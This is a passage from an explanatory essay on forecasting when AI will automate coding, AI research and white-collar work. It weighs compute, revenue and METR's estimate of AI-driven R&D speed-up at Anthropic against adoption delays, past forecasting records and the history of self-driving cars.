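| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |

The lowest uplift comes from a METR study that may have understated the effect, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The uplift of 4 is the average answer in an April survey of Anthropic employees, who may overestimate their own gains. By October, some reported in informal polls that AI made them 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

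The third method uses revenue, so customers' spending directly affects the forecast. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. It expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, then estimated how much revenue a developer would have when it first built an automated coder.

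Suppose, for illustration, that this happens at $1 trillion a year. Starting from Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, reaching that level would take 18 months if revenue grew sixfold each year and nearly four years if it doubled each year. The 47% growth in Anthropic's third quarter is equivalent to 4.7-fold growth a year, slightly below the group's range. Revenue can also grow without better models, for example if a company shifts chips from research to serving customers.

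All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring. But all three assume that the rapid growth of the last few years will continue in some form. The forecasters also chose many of the inputs by judgement, and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that supported their existing views.

### If investment stops growing

Investors' money affects these dates mainly through computing power. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that better methods were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance by nearly two thirds a year. On those figures, extra computing power accounts for about 60% of progress.

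The capabilities index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, and Naam reports that five points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Together these imply a doubling every four months. Removing the contribution from computing growth, or doubling the overall pace, changes the horizon forecast as follows:

| Case | Index points per year | Doubling time | Time from 3 hours 6 minutes to 40 hours |
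|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power stops growing | 6 | 10 months | 37 months |
| Recent trend | 15 | 4 months | 15 months |
| Progress goes twice as fast | 30 | 2 months | 7 months |

A real halt would probably delay progress by more than the first row suggests, because researchers also need computing power to test new methods.

AI progress could slow even without a collapse in investment. If the largest technology companies kept raising their capital spending by 77% a year, the increase they planned for 2026, that spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029, or more than 3% of the world's current yearly output. Few investors would fund that without much higher revenue.

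The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed to another limit. Developers could at first expand reinforcement learning with little extra computing power because it was such a small part of training. When it accounts for 1% of the computing power used in training, making it ten times larger raises the total by 9%. Once it accounts for half, the same expansion multiplies the total by 5.5. Some of the recent gains may therefore be hard to repeat, because they took unusually little extra computing power.

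### If AI speeds up its own research

AI could also speed progress up by helping to develop its successors. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

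METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The effect of AI alone would then be:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Forecasters were surprised by how much AI had sped up progress. Even in the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speedup of 1.7 times or more by November was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues therefore moved their forecasts to earlier dates. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

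Lifland and colleagues reached the 2027 date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gives late 2027, and employees' reported speed-ups give mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their old model that match METR's estimate gives February 2027. This last result deserves the least weight because the old model had just failed badly and only a few of its runs fit the new evidence. They haven't settled why it failed.

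METR's estimate is uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included every developer's models. Anthropic may have been catching up after an unusually slow period. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in the work that open-ended requests involve.

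The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR is confident that the computing power used for training didn't start growing faster. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Money can also buy more staff and experiments, so both findings could be partly right.

Whether this kind of speed-up keeps growing depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that each time AI becomes twice as good at research, it contributes twice as much research effort. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, it takes 75% as long (1.5 / 2), and progress keeps accelerating until something else runs short, such as chips for experiments. If the next doubling needs three times as much effort, it takes 50% longer and progress slows. METR saw no major bottleneck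 that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but that some people are overreacting to them. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, though, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

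An AI company could have a superhuman AI researcher before it has a system that customers can trust with almost any request. AI research happens inside a few companies, mostly on computers, and software can check many of the results. Lifland and colleagues expect such a researcher to speed up the work, so that general systems follow soon afterwards. That is plausible, but it adds another uncertain step to the forecast.

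### How long will customers take to use it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption takes longest because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise, and regulators have to decide what to allow. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked.

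This would be bad for a developer such as Anthropic, which earns money only when customers use its systems but has already committed to years of payments for computing power.

One argument for fast adoption is that customers can use AI on computers and phones they already own. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI advances very quickly, projected that developers' revenue would grow extremely fast. According to a comment in Second Thoughts, actual revenue has since overtaken the scenario's figures. A separate argument is that AI companies can be their own first customers. If agents speed up AI research, capability can grow rapidly while most other businesses are still deciding whether to buy.

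Neither reply fully answers Narayanan and Kapoor. A company can buy AI quickly and still take years to change how it works, and the gap between coding activity and finished software suggests this is happening. But a developer can grow quickly while most businesses adopt AI slowly, if a few large customers spend heavily, as Anthropic's do.

Forecasters who expect large effects also seem to expect them to take time. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, a higher chance than they gave any other level offered. They gave 24% to an impact like agriculture's and 11% to a larger one. On Metaculus, a few dozen forecasters predict that the world economy will be growing by about 7% a year five years after AGI. They expect about 40% of the US population covered by the employment statistics to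 have jobs, compared with roughly 60% today.

### How have earlier forecasts done?

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on well-defined problems. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

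In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems with $1 million prizes, by 2040. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had produced with Claude. The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) reports that the proof passed the main independent technical checks, though the institute that awards the prize hasn't recognised it. If the proof stands, it came very early but is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040.

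Other forecasts were too early. In July 2023, Metaculus expected weakly general AI in January 2026, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). By late 2025 the median had moved to October 2027, and the January 2026 date has since passed. The change may reflect the question's criteria more than the pace of AI progress. A bettor on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because a single system had to pass every test, including the game Montezuma's Revenge. Few customers would pay for a system because it can play that game, so companies have little reason to meet the definition even if they could.

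In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By August, their group estimated 70% to 90%. The scenario was always faster than its forecasters' median expectations. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the forecast behind it, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

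One large early error was in predicting how useful AI would be in practice. Second Thoughts quotes an estimate that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. But if METR's figures for Anthropic are right, the speed-up went from far behind the forecast to about five months ahead of it within the year.

The record gives some support for two changes to forecasts. Forecasts for tests with clear answers should probably be earlier than most experts have given, and forecasts for dependable help with messy work should probably be somewhat later than test scores suggest. METR's findings at Anthropic are the strongest reason to doubt the second change, although they come mainly from tests.

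### Does commercial incentive tell us when?

Companies with a lot to gain will try hard, but that doesn't fix a date. In simple terms:

chance of success by a date = chance of a serious effort × chance that the effort succeeds by then

Suppose strong commercial incentives raise the chance of a serious effort from 60% to 95%. If such an effort has a 30% chance of succeeding by 2030, the overall chance rises from 18% to about 29%. Developers are already making a very serious effort, so learning that the possible profits are even larger can hardly raise the chance of one.

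Self-driving cars are a warning that such forecasts can be too early. Google began developing them in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use one within five years. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. By 2022, companies had spent about $100 billion on the technology. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint developer, Argo AI, that year, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025, it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a handful of American cities.

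Investors in self-driving cars were right that the technology was possible and people would pay for it, but many were wrong about when it would arrive. Early self-driving cars could handle ordinary traffic, but developers then spent years on rare situations such as roadworks and confused pedestrians. A system that takes on almost any request faces a similar problem, because unusual requests are common in total even though each one may be rare.

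Money affects how soon these systems arrive if progress depends on something it can buy. More computing power seems to have helped language models more directly than extra funding helped self-driving cars. But computing power may help less with judgement, where developers don't yet have a good way to reward the right answer.

Commercial incentives may also bias the people who make forecasts. Anthropic predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, which Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes as unlikely. Inc. Russia reports that in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. Both companies benefit if investors expect rapid progress. But they also see models that outsiders can't, and they don't always exaggerate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development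 amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its research was accelerating.

The comparison with cars also shows why AI developers can stay in business even if they are wrong about the date. A robotaxi saves little labour until the company can remove the driver, so robotaxi developers had to pay for years of work with almost no revenue. A general-purpose AI that handles only some requests, with a person checking the results, can already earn billions of dollars a year.
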